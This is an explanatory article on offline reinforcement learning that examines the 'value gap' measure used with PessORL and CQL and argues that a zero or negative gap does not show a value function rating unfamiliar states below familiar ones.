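# Value gaps: testing whether a learned value function rates unfamiliar states below familiar ones

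## What is a value gap, and why measure it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Many methods learn a value function, which predicts how much future reward the agent will collect from a given situation. If the training data are a fixed set of recordings, nothing corrects the function's predictions for situations missing from the recordings, and those predictions can be far too high. To look for such errors, researchers compute the value gap, which is the highest value the function gives to any possible situation minus the average value it gives to the situations in the training data.

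### States, rewards and values

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room to a charging dock. The floor is a grid of squares. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. Moving onto the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the crossing, and every other move gives 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either by naming one action or by giving each action a probability.

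The agent's rewards are also discounted. Each step it has to wait for a reward multiplies that reward's value by a discount factor, γ, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the straight path crosses three squares, A, B and C, with the dock just beyond C. From C, the robot earns its 10 on the next move, so C has a value of 10. From B, the reward comes one move later, so B has a value of 9, and A, one move further back, has a value of 8.1. These are the true values of the three squares under the policy of going straight.

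The value function V(s) is a learned prediction of this quantity, the total discounted future reward from state s. The Q-function, Q(s,a), predicts the same total assuming the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. For square B, Q(B, straight) should be 9. Square X, beside B, is full of loose cable that jams the robot's wheels, so the robot earns nothing more there and Q(B, sidestep) should be 0. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy would choose in s. Some systems learn V directly. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, does this and can therefore use videos of people as well as the robot's own runs.

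### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns online tries out its policy, records what happens and trains on the new records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one where the agent gets a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment. Each record in the dataset holds a state s, the action a that a person or program took there, the reward r, and the next state s′. Offline learning is useful in medicine because hospitals have years of treatment histories but wouldn't let a half-trained policy treat patients.

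A policy that merely repeats the recorded behaviour gains nothing over it. To do better, the agent has to estimate what would have happened had it acted differently, and this is where the value function comes in. Most methods train it with the Bellman backup, which moves the prediction for a recorded state and action towards a target made from the reward plus the discounted next prediction. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, the target is

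$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

In one record, the robot moves from A to B and earns 0. If the best prediction at B is the correct value, 9, the target for Q(A, straight) is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is also correct. Each backup carries information about the dock one square back along the path, so the agent can learn about the start of a crossing without waiting for it to end. But because the target is partly a prediction, errors spread backwards in the same way.

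### How one bad prediction spreads

Suppose every recorded crossing goes straight. The data then don't include the result of a sidestep at B, so no backup ever sets Q(B, sidestep), but the function still returns a number for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the simplest case, a table with one entry per state and action, where an entry with no data keeps its arbitrary starting value and the maximum in the target may still select it. A neural network instead extrapolates a value for an untried action from what it has learned elsewhere.

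Suppose the number for the sidestep is 30. The target for Q(A, straight) is now 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than three times the true value, and the target for the move into A from the square before it would be 0.9 × 27 = 24.3. Both values are wrong even though the data cover both moves well. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q will also sidestep into the cable at B.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into a formula. Write ζₖ(s,a) for the total error of the Q-function after k rounds of training, and δₖ(s,a) for the error that round k itself adds by failing to match its target. Then

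$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each round discounts the old error at the next state and adds new error. Training keeps δ small where there are data, because it minimises δ there, but it does nothing to reduce δ elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues mapped the errors in a small gridworld and found that ordinary backups carried large errors from the thinly covered region into the well-covered one.

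With a neural network, the damage may not fade with distance, despite discounting. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, point out that networks are smooth, so raising the value of one action tends to raise the values of similar ones. If one of those is the overestimated action that produced the target, the target rises too, and the next backup raises all these values again. They prove that training by gradient descent can then diverge to infinity.

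Errors in the predicted values of untried actions need not be biased to begin with, but the target uses the maximum prediction, which favours errors that are too high. Suppose three untried actions all have a true value of 5, with predictions of 1, 5 and 9. The predictions are right on average, yet the target uses the 9. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called unrealistic values for unseen state-action pairs extrapolation error, and observed that maximisation turns even unbiased errors of this sort into persistent overestimation. The more candidate actions there are, the more likely it is that one has a large positive error.

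Where the actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, an algorithm can't check them one by one, so many algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output actions with a high predicted value. Optimisation changes the actor for as long as some change raises Q, whether Q is high because the action is good or because the data contain no evidence about it. *SMAC* (2026) describes the feedback that follows, in which a bad action raises the target and the raised target reinforces the choice of that action. If the robot were learning online, it would sidestep, jam and earn nothing, and the next backup would lower the estimate of 30. An offline agent never collects that experience, so it has no record of the jam with which to correct the estimate.

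The effect is large in experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In their most telling test, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same growing dataset. The only difference was that one of them collected the data. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the collector's stayed stable. In another test, an agent trained only on a million steps of expert data still drifted towards actions the expert never took and failed to learn.

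Kumar and colleagues ran a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The predicted values were large and positive, while the actual returns were negative. Enlarging the dataset did not eliminate the difference, so a shortage of data does not explain the overestimation either.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The discussion so far has been about actions, but states can also be out of distribution (OOD). An action is OOD in a given state if it rarely or never appears there in the data, such as the sidestep at B. A state is OOD if it is unlike the states in the training data, such as the cable square X, which no recorded crossing touches. States similar to those in the data are in-distribution.

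There is no single standard for how much a state must differ from the training data to count as OOD. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, use "unseen" for states that the training data do not include. This definition works on a grid, but when a state consists of real numbers, practically every new state is absent from the data, even one that differs from a recorded state only in the sixth decimal place. Such states need a threshold. For actions, Kumar and colleagues use the probability that the data-collecting policy takes them, and treat anything below a chosen cutoff as outside the data's support. Any test on OOD states has to make a similar choice and state it.

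Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states cause harm at different times. A backup looks up Q at a next state s′ from the dataset, but the policy or the maximum supplies the action, which may not appear in the dataset. Backups can therefore query OOD actions throughout training, but not OOD states. Levine and colleagues conclude that, for the standard algorithms, a shift in states doesn't affect training and harms only the finished policy's performance. In the room, no record starts or ends on X, so no target uses V(X), and an error in it can't corrupt other values. No target corrects V(X) either, so the network could put it at 40 without affecting the training error.

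The problem arises at deployment, when a slipping wheel or one bad action puts the robot on X. The robot must then choose among actions whose values are all extrapolations, and a poor choice may take it even further from anything it has seen. Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to illustrate how quickly such mistakes can add up. Even when every recorded state is labelled with the optimal action, the best available upper bound on the number of mistakes made by a policy trained on those labels grows with the square of the task's length. If the labels instead cover the states that the policy itself visits, the bound grows only linearly.

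More data from the same source do not always help here. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) considers states that combine familiar objects in new ways, for instance in simulated roundabout traffic. If a combination never occurs in the training environment, more driving there will not produce it, and the values predicted for it remain highly unreliable.

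An inflated state value can also lead an agent toward that state. This happens most directly when the agent plans by comparing the values of the states it could reach next. At B, such a planner would compare a value of 40 on one side with 10 straight ahead. It can also happen with a Q-function if learning continues after deployment. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives an example with two states. Offline training teaches the agent the right action in the first state, but the second state is absent from the data and keeps an arbitrary high value. Eventually the agent explores, reaches the second state, and backs up that high value into the action that led there. It then prefers the wrong action, and its performance drops until further experience corrects the error.

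Wang and colleagues found sharp drops of this kind when they started three algorithms from near-optimal policies and let them continue learning online in two simulated environments. Every algorithm lost performance in at least one environment. They call overestimated unseen states "a likely culprit", and that wording seems to fit the evidence, because they also found another possible cause. When SAC took over from an offline policy, it shifted towards OOD actions with high initial values in familiar states. The experiments do not show how much of the loss came from each cause.

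### The gap and its intuitive reading

It would be useful, then, to know before deployment whether a value function has a spot like X. The training error cannot reveal one, and putting the robot on every square to compare prediction with outcome is what offline learning was supposed to avoid. Li and colleagues, who were testing a pessimistic method (one that deliberately lowers predicted values where data are missing), computed the following quantity from the value function alone:

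$$\Delta = \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V(s)\big].$$

Here 𝒮 is the state space, the set of all possible states, and 𝒟 is the dataset. The first term is the highest predicted value over 𝒮, and the second is the mean predicted value over the states recorded in 𝒟.

Suppose the learned values of A, B and C are correct and the recordings visit the three squares equally often. Their mean value is (8.1 + 9 + 10) / 3, or about 9.03. If V(X) is 40 and that is the highest value in the room, the gap is about 30.97. If a change to the training lowers V(X) to 2, and no other unvisited square exceeds 10, the highest value is the 10 at C and the gap falls to about 0.97.

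Cases like these lead to an intuitive reading of the gap, which needs testing before anyone relies on it. A large positive gap suggests that the function has inflated values somewhere off the data. A gap near zero suggests that it has none, and Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that it indicates lower values at OOD states than at in-distribution states. The gap is appealing because calculating it requires neither true values nor further contact with the environment, and because it summarises the function's behaviour over an entire state space in one number that a researcher can plot during training.

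Testing it requires distinguishing the true gap from the sampled gap. The *true gap* is Δ as defined above, with the maximum taken over the whole state space, and it cannot be negative. On a grid of a few hundred squares, a computer can find it by checking every square. When a state is a long list of joint angles and velocities, a computer can't check every state, so one can compute only the *sampled gap*, which takes the maximum over a finite set of sampled states. The two gaps are equal only if the sample includes a state with the highest value.

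*Separation* is the degree to which V ranks in-distribution states above OOD states. One can measure it by repeatedly drawing one state of each kind at random and counting how often the in-distribution state has the higher value. The result depends on the order of the values, not their size, and reflects the full range of both groups, whereas the gap depends on the single highest-valued state and an average. Measuring separation also requires deciding which states count as OOD, which the gap formula does not require because its maximum is taken over familiar and unfamiliar states alike.

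## Where does the measure come from, and what did its authors find?

The value gap for states comes from a similar measurement for actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced a pessimistic method, CQL, in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. To check it, they compared the highest Q among randomly sampled actions with the Q of the action in the data. A year later, Li and colleagues built on CQL with PessORL (Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning), which extended both the penalty and the measurement from actions to states. Both papers used the measurement to check a new training method that already pushed the measured quantity down, which limits what the results can prove.

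### The action-value gap in CQL

CQL keeps the ordinary Bellman backup and adds a regulariser, a term in the training objective that pushes the learned function towards a wanted shape. In the version the paper relies on most, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

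Here y is the Bellman target, π_β is the behaviour policy (the policy that collected the data), and α sets the strength of the regulariser. Log-sum-exp (log Σ exp) is a smooth approximation of the maximum, because the largest Q dominates the sum. The first bracket is therefore roughly the highest Q at a recorded state minus the average Q of the actions recorded there.

In the earlier example of square B, suppose going straight has its correct value of 9 and the untried sidestep has a value of 30. The log-sum-exp of 9 and 30 is 30 to many decimal places, so the bracket is 21, and training can reduce it by lowering the 30. When the sidestep's value has fallen to 9, the bracket is log 2, about 0.69, and the downward push on the sidestep has halved. At 0, the sidestep contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the push is almost zero.

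Kumar and colleagues derive this expression in stages. They begin with a cruder penalty that lowers Q for actions drawn from a chosen distribution, μ. With a large enough α, and under some assumptions about the data, this keeps every Q at a recorded state at or below its true value. That is more cautious than necessary, because the agent acts on the policy's overall value, not on each Q separately. So they add a term that raises Q for recorded actions. An individual Q may now be too high, but the policy's average Q at a recorded state is still at or below its true value when μ matches the policy. Finally, they choose μ to favour the actions with the highest Q, with a bonus for spreading μ across actions. Solving for the best μ produces the log-sum-exp.

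In a table with one entry per state and action, the effect of one round of training is easy to write down. The new entry is the ordinary target minus a correction:

$$\hat{Q}^{k+1}(s,a)=\mathcal{B}\hat{Q}^{k}(s,a)-\alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right],$$

where 𝓑Q̂ᵏ is the target computed from the previous round. Suppose, for this calculation only, that one recorded robot in ten did sidestep at B, and that μ picks each of the two actions half the time. The correction raises Q(B, straight) by 4α/9 and lowers Q(B, sidestep) by 4α. Averaged over the recorded behaviour, the two changes cancel, because 0.9 × 4/9 equals 0.1 × 4. Averaged over μ, they come to about −1.78α. In one round, the recorded behaviour has gained 1.78α on the alternative.

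Kumar and colleagues call such an update gap-expanding. They prove that the average Q of the behaviour policy's actions minus the average Q of μ's actions is larger under CQL than under exact backups with no penalty. This holds at every state and in every round, provided α is large enough to outweigh any errors carried over from earlier rounds. The proof is for Q-values stored in a table, and because it compares averages, it doesn't limit the highest Q at a state.

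To see whether neural networks behave in the same way, they plotted a different quantity, the action-value gap:

$$\hat{\Delta}^{k}=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{a'_1,\dots,a'_N\sim\text{Unif}}\hat{Q}^{k}(s,a')-\hat{Q}^{k}(s,a)\Big].$$

To compute the action-value gap, one draws N other actions uniformly at random for each recorded state and action, finds the highest Q among them and subtracts the Q of the recorded action. The gap is the average of these differences over the dataset. Kumar and colleagues use sampling because they cannot maximise Q exactly over continuous actions, but they do not give N in their description of the plots. Sampling also allows the gap to be negative, because the random actions may all have a lower Q than the recorded one. An exact maximum would include the recorded action, so it could not be lower.

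The tests used Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and two standard datasets. Hopper-expert was recorded from a nearly deterministic expert and covers a narrow range of states and actions, while hopper-medium was recorded from a weaker policy and is more varied. The comparison method was BEAR, from the 2019 paper on bootstrapping error. BEAR keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but doesn't regularise the Q-function.

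BEAR's gap was positive on both datasets. On hopper-expert it rose throughout training, and the policy eventually got worse, an effect Kumar and colleagues call unlearning. On hopper-medium the gap was smaller, and performance fluctuated without a sudden collapse. CQL showed no unlearning, and its gap was generally negative on both datasets. Kumar and colleagues attribute BEAR's high values to the network's generalisation, since BEAR's constraint keeps the targets away from untried actions but cannot stop a change at one action from raising the Q-value of another. They note that the problem persists even with a million samples.

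BEAR's rising curve is the more useful result, because nothing in BEAR's objective pushes the gap down. The gap rose on the dataset where the policy later failed, but this is one method and one dataset, and the positive gap on hopper-medium came with no such failure. CQL's negative curve is harder to interpret, because its regulariser lowers a soft maximum that the program estimates from ten uniformly random actions and ten actions of the current policy at each state. Low values at random actions are therefore close to what the objective trains for.

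In the main experiments, however, Kumar and colleagues set a threshold, τ, and let the program adjust α. When the bracket exceeds τ, α grows and strengthens the penalty. When the bracket is below τ, α shrinks towards zero. For tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper, τ was 10. If the plotted runs used that setting, training would have allowed a positive discrepancy, but the readings were still negative. A stricter threshold of 2 failed in preliminary runs, sometimes driving α into the millions and the Q-values down to around minus one million.

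### From actions to states

CQL's penalty applies only at recorded states. In the room, it can lower the value of sidestepping at B, but not the value of X, the square full of loose cable. Kumar and colleagues restricted the penalty because backups never use the values of unrecorded states, though they acknowledged that the policy might reach such states when deployed. Li and colleagues, who presented PessORL at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021, addressed that problem. They wanted a value function that is high near the data and low elsewhere, so that an agent that strays will return to familiar states.

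To lower values at unfamiliar states, a program first has to recognise them. PessORL trains five dynamics models on the dataset before it trains the value function. Each is a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts how the state will change. Where the recordings show what happens, the five networks should make similar predictions. Where there are no recordings, nothing makes them agree, and their disagreement serves as the sign that a state is OOD. For a state s, Li and colleagues compute

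$$u(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(a|s)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i(s,a)-\bar{f}(s,a)\big)^2\right],$$

where fᵢ is the change predicted by model i, f̄ is the mean of the predictions and n is 5.

Say the models predict how many squares forward the robot will move. At B, they might predict 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives a disagreement of 0.004. At X, where no robot has been, they might predict 0, 1, −1, 2 and 0.5, which gives a disagreement of 1. The measure has no fixed cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar. PessORL instead turns the disagreements of a set of sampled states into weights that add up to one:

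$$\zeta(s_i)=\frac{u(s_i)}{\sum_j u(s_j)}.$$

If the sample consists of A, B, C and X, and A, B and C each have a disagreement of 0.004, X receives a weight of about 0.988 and the others about 0.004 each.

Li and colleagues checked the disagreement measure in a simulated maze where a point must reach a goal. They mapped disagreement across the maze, beside a map of training data density. Disagreement tended to be high where the data were sparse, as it should be. They add that the estimate may be imprecise in high-dimensional spaces, where no such map is available.

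The weights then enter a penalty on the value function:

$$G=\log\sum_i\zeta(s_i)\exp V(s_i)-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}[V(s)].$$

PessORL multiplies G by a factor ε and adds the result to CQL's objective. Training therefore jointly minimises the Bellman error, the penalty on untried actions and the new penalty on unfamiliar states. V(s) is the average Q under the current policy, so it needs no separate network.

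The formula is derived the same way as CQL's. Li and colleagues start with the average V under some distribution over unfamiliar states and subtract the average V in the data. They then choose the distribution that maximizes this difference minus a term that grows as the distribution moves away from ζ. That distribution gives each state a probability proportional to ζ(s) exp V(s), and substituting it into the objective produces the log-sum-exp. The penalty on a state is therefore strongest when the dynamics models disagree about it and the value function rates it highly. Li and colleagues argue that, because high values dominate the sum, PessORL can work with a rougher estimate of uncertainty than a method that subtracts the uncertainty directly.

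PessORL also needs states at which to evaluate the penalty. The simulated robots' state spaces have no bounds, so it draws these states from a sampling box. For each coordinate of the state, such as a joint angle, the box extends ten standard deviations either side of the mean. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the current training batch of 256 records, so the box changes a little from batch to batch. The paper does not give the number of states drawn at each step.

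Fixing ε in advance made the value function too conservative and the policy failed, so Li and colleagues borrowed the budget τ from CQL, which they describe as a threshold on the discrepancy G. ε grows when G is above τ and goes to zero when G is below it, which switches off the penalty. They set τ to 0 for Hopper, 10 for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, the other three robots from the same benchmark, and 20 for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand.

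The objective printed in the PessORL paper does not quite match this description. It has the form εG − τ, and the program chooses ε to maximize it. Because τ is outside the product, any positive G would make ε grow, regardless of the budget τ. The intended form must be ε(G − τ), which matches the written explanation and the corresponding formula in the CQL paper. The error makes no difference for Hopper, where τ is zero, but for the other tasks the printed formula would give a much stricter method than the one the text describes.

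### How the penalty resembles the gap

G and the value gap, Δ, both subtract the average value in the data. They differ only in what stands before the minus sign, where the gap has a maximum and the penalty has a weighted log-sum-exp. Since the weights add up to one, that expression lies between two familiar quantities:

$$\sum_i\zeta(s_i)V(s_i)\;\le\;\log\sum_i\zeta(s_i)\exp V(s_i)\;\le\;\max_i V(s_i).$$

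The right-hand inequality holds because replacing every V in the sum with the highest one cannot make the sum smaller. The left-hand one follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. G is therefore a soft version of the sampled gap over the same states and never exceeds that gap.

How close the log-sum-exp is to the maximum depends on the weight of the highest-valued state. The log-sum-exp is at least that state's value plus the logarithm of its weight, because the sum is at least as large as that state's term. With a weight of one in a thousand, the log-sum-exp is therefore at most about 6.9 below the maximum. That gap hardly matters if values differ by hundreds, and the penalty then acts on something very close to the maximum, but if values differ by less than one, the penalty behaves more like a weighted average. Rescaling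 the rewards would therefore change how the penalty behaves, even though it would not change the ranking of the states.

In the room example, when V(X) is 40, G is about 30.95 with the weights given above, almost the same as the gap of 30.97. Reducing G means reducing V(X), so as long as X is badly overrated, minimising the penalty has the same effect as minimising the gap.

The gap and G diverge when V(X) is low. If V(X) falls to 2, the gap is still about 0.97, while G is about −4.1. C now has the highest value, but the dynamics models make similar predictions about C, so it gets little weight. The penalty can therefore be negative on a sample where the gap is positive.

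One can also calculate where training would stop lowering V(X). With a budget of 0, G reaches the threshold when V(X) has fallen to about 9, roughly the average value in the data. With a budget of 10, G reaches it when V(X) is about 19, still nearly twice the highest value that the recordings support.

If the sum has no weights at all, the bounds shift. For n sampled states,

$$\max_i V(s_i)\;\le\;\log\sum_i\exp V(s_i)\;\le\;\max_i V(s_i)+\log n.$$

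If a thousand states all have a value of 10, the weighted log-sum-exp is exactly 10 and the unweighted one is about 16.9. The difference, log n, does not depend on V, so it would not affect training with a fixed multiplier. It does matter with a budget, because the program compares the whole expression with τ. The unweighted penalty can therefore stay active when the weighted one would have switched off.

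### The measurements

Li and colleagues introduced Δ to check whether PessORL changed the values of OOD states. In the main part of the paper, they plotted it during training on the hopper-medium-v0 dataset for PessORL, CQL and BEAR. They report that PessORL kept the gap "non-positive", as they had hoped, and that this agrees with their theorem on the average values of OOD and in-distribution states. An appendix repeats the Hopper measurement, adds walker2d-medium-v0, a dataset from a simulated two-legged robot, and compares several altered versions of PessORL over three training runs with different random seeds. There they describe the original method's gap as close to zero.

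One altered version, PessORL-uniform, drops the weights and treats all sampled states alike. This avoids having to build the weights from the dynamics models, but the policy got lower returns than both PessORL and CQL. Its gap was "either not pessimistic enough or too pessimistic", depending on the task. Li and colleagues attribute this to losing the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar states, so that the penalty acts on values in the wrong places. The shift of log n may also have contributed, because their formula for this version has an unweighted sum. If the code followed that formula and kept the same budget, the effective threshold was lower than in the original.

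The other two versions remove the penalty on states and make the agent cautious in other ways. PessORL-unc trains the Q-function exactly as CQL does, but subtracts a multiple of the dynamics models' disagreement from each Q when it improves the policy. PessORL-OPIQ adjusts Q using an estimate of how often the state and action occur in the data. It reverses a method from online learning, so that rarely tried actions look worse instead of better. It also starts training from pessimistic values.

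PessORL-unc and PessORL-OPIQ earned similar returns, below CQL and PessORL and above BEAR, but their gaps differed more. PessORL-unc had one of the highest gaps in the comparison. Li and colleagues judge that PessORL-OPIQ was not pessimistic enough on Hopper and too pessimistic on Walker2d. They conclude that neither version can control the gap, and suggest that both would need a very accurate estimate of uncertainty to perform well.

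The returns in the table are the paper's averages over four seeds on the four "medium" datasets. A policy whose training stopped early collected each dataset. The returns are on the benchmark's usual scale, where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | BEAR | CQL | PessORL | PessORL's budget τ | Gap plotted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 50.08 | 63.04 | 76.39 | 0 | Yes |
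| walker2d-medium | 34.20 | 70.67 | 75.95 | 10 | Yes |
| halfcheetah-medium | 41.25 | 48.66 | 49.21 | 10 | No |
| ant-medium | −45.78 | 51.29 | 85.31 | 10 | No |

PessORL has the highest score of the three methods on each dataset. On HalfCheetah it beats CQL by 0.55, which is about the reported spread of its own results. On Ant it beats CQL by 34 points, but it beats behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and scored 83.42, by only about 2 points. Both methods' results there have spreads of more than 8 points, so the 2-point lead is little evidence that PessORL is better than behaviour cloning.

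PessORL's lead over CQL on Walker2d depends on which CQL score one uses. Li and colleagues ran the baselines from the published code and got 70.67 for CQL, below PessORL's 75.95. Kumar and colleagues had reported 79.2 for CQL on the same task, also averaged over four seeds. Both scores could be correct, because offline training is sensitive to details of software and settings. Of the two tasks with a plotted gap, PessORL is ahead of both CQL scores only on Hopper, where Kumar and colleagues had reported 58.0.

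### What the gap curves can support

On Hopper, PessORL's training raises the penalty whenever the soft gap is above zero. Li and colleagues then measure a closely related gap and find it at or below zero. This mostly shows that the optimiser worked, which is useful to know because training can fail to meet its own objective. An evaluation on newly sampled states would also show that the lower values extend beyond the states used in each training step. But the result is weak evidence that the value function is right about unfamiliar states in any sense other than the one the penalty enforces.

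The measurement is only partly circular. A familiar state with a tiny weight could have a high value without changing G much, but it would still count in full towards the maximum. CQL and BEAR don't penalise the values of unfamiliar states, so this problem doesn't affect their curves. On Walker2d the budget was 10, so training allowed a soft gap of up to 10. A measured gap near zero is therefore somewhat more informative there than on Hopper. How much more depends on the scale, because when predicted values run into the hundreds, a gap of 10 also looks close to zero on a graph.

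A more basic problem is that the paper does not explain how the authors computed the maximum in the plotted gap. The definition takes the highest value over the whole state space, which is unbounded in Hopper, so they must have used a finite sample or a search. If they sampled states from the same box as the penalty, the plotted gap is almost the training term with a hard maximum in place of the soft one. If they drew the states from somewhere else, the reading could be quite different. Any negative reading means that the maximum left out every recorded state with an above-average value, since including even one would have kept the gap above zero.

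The curve for PessORL-unc is similarly ambiguous. This version keeps both the learned Q-values and the lower values left after subtracting the uncertainty, and the paper doesn't specify which set the gap was computed from. Suppose that in the room the learned V(X) is 40, the subtraction lowers it by 35, and the familiar squares lose practically nothing. The gap is then about 30.97 before the subtraction and about 0.97 after it. Only the lower values guide the policy. If the curve shows the learned values, a high gap is unsurprising and doesn't mean the subtraction failed, because the subtraction doesn't change those values.

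The variants also cast doubt on any simple link between the gap and performance. On Walker2d, PessORL-unc had one of the highest gaps and PessORL-OPIQ had one so low that the authors called it too pessimistic, yet their policies performed about equally well. However, this compares only two methods on three seeds, and the methods also differ in other ways.

The phrase "too pessimistic" also changes how to interpret the measure. When Li and colleagues define the gap, they aim to avoid high values. In the ablations, a gap can also be too low, and the best value is somewhere near zero. They set no lower limit in advance and interpret the gaps alongside the returns, so it is hard to say whether the gap alone would have identified the weaker methods. An engineer with only a fixed dataset would have to interpret the gap without the returns.

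It is also not obvious how a lower gap would raise the return. PessORL's policy network learns from the Q-values of actions at recorded states, and no Bellman target uses V(X). Lowering V(X) can therefore affect the robot's choice at B only through the weights that the network shares across states. PessORL's better return on Hopper might come from this effect or from the other half of the penalty, which raises the values of familiar states, but the experiments do not separate the two.

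The range of tests is also small. The gap curves cover two tasks and a few closely related algorithms, although the returns cover 16 datasets for four simulated robots and eight for the robotic hand. Li and colleagues report no gap for the maze, which would have been a good place to measure one. They trained the agent there on about a thousand expert runs from a single starting point and then tested it from random ones, deliberately putting it in unfamiliar states. PessORL outperformed the other methods on both versions of the maze. They could already plot their uncertainty estimate at every place on the map, so they could have approximated the true gap on a fine grid and compared it with how well the agent recovered.

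Other researchers kept working on pessimism about states. *State-Aware Proximal Pessimistic Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that methods that only compare policies, ignoring differences in the states those policies visit, can be too pessimistic at some states and not pessimistic enough at others. In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues also note that existing methods had focused on conservative Q-functions, and they estimate conservative state values instead.

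It is less clear whether anyone has adopted Li and colleagues' measure, and its use is hard to trace because "value gap" has other meanings. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024), for example, uses the term for the difference between the expected return of the best possible policy and that of the learned one. That difference should shrink to zero as the dataset grows, and measuring it requires the true returns. Li and colleagues' measure was meant to avoid that requirement by comparing predicted values.

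## What does a zero or negative gap prove?

By definition, the true gap cannot be negative, and it is zero only if practically every recorded state has the same value. A negative estimate therefore has to come from sampling, and a value function that doesn't rank states can have a gap of zero. Li and colleagues report that PessORL kept the gap at or below zero on Hopper. They read this as a sign that the value function rates unfamiliar states below familiar ones, but the result doesn't support that reading.

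### Why the true gap is never negative

Let M be the highest value that V takes anywhere in the state space. Every recorded state belongs to the state space, so its value is at most M. The gap is the average amount by which recorded states fall short of M:

$$\Delta = M-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}[V(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M-V(s)\big]\ge 0.$$

None of these shortfalls is negative, so their average isn't either. The average is zero only if every shortfall is zero, which means that every recorded state has the value M. (If 𝒟 is a continuous distribution and not a finite list, a set of states with total probability zero may be an exception. If V rises without limit over an unbounded state space, there is no M and the gap is infinite.)

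If the true gap is near zero but not equal to it, almost all recorded states must still have values close to the highest value, M. By Markov's inequality, if the true gap is η, at most a fraction η/t of the recorded states can have values t or more below M. With a gap of 1, for instance, at most a tenth of the recorded states can have values 10 or more below M.

Correct value functions rarely look like that. In the room, the correct values of A, B and C alone keep the gap at about 0.97 or more, however low the value of X is. On Hopper, a robot about to topple has much less reward ahead of it than one in mid-stride. If a dataset contains both states, a value function with a true gap of zero wrongly gives them the same value.

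A negative reading shows that every sampled state has a value below the data mean. At least one recorded state must have a value at or above that mean, so the sample missed all such states, even though the program had them on disk. The reading gives no information about states outside the sample, and the state with the highest value must be one of them.

This follows only if the reading is clearly negative, because the mean may itself be an estimate. Suppose the values on the data have a standard deviation of 14, and a program estimates their mean from 256 independently drawn records. The standard error is then 14/16, or about 0.9, so noise could explain a reading of −1 but not one of −25. Averaging V over the whole offline dataset, which is finite, avoids this error.

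### Splitting the gap in two

Even a correctly computed gap mixes two quantities. Write M_𝒟 for the highest value among the recorded states. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\big(M-M_{\mathcal{D}}\big)}_{\text{off-data excess}}+\underbrace{\big(M_{\mathcal{D}}-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}[V(s)]\big)}_{\text{data spread}}.$$

The off-data excess is the highest value of any state minus the highest value of any recorded state. It is zero if a recorded state has the highest value. Only this part of the gap can provide evidence about OOD states, and it needs some caution when states are continuous, because the highest-valued state may be unrecorded but close to a recorded one.

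The data spread depends only on the recorded states. It is large when the dataset contains both good and bad states, for example when some runs succeed and others fail, or when a run starts far from its reward and ends close to it. When V(X) was 40, the gap of 30.97 consisted of an off-data excess of 30 and a data spread of 0.97. Lowering V(X) to 2 removed the excess but did not change the spread.

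The spread can change greatly without any error in the value function. Suppose the path to the dock crosses 20 squares instead of three. The correct values run from 10 at the last square down to about 1.35 at the first, with a mean of about 4.39. The gap grows nearly sixfold, to about 5.61, only because the path is longer. A researcher comparing the two gaps would wrongly conclude that the second value function had a worse problem with unfamiliar states, even though both value functions are correct.

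Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. The benchmark that Li and colleagues used includes "medium-expert" datasets, which mix runs from a mediocre policy with runs from an expert. This mixture probably has a wider spread of values than the expert runs alone, so a larger gap on it would not be surprising.

Treating a smaller gap as better is also risky. Once the off-data excess is zero, the only way to reduce the true gap further is to shrink the differences between recorded states. An agent needs those differences to rank C above A.

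### Four value functions compared

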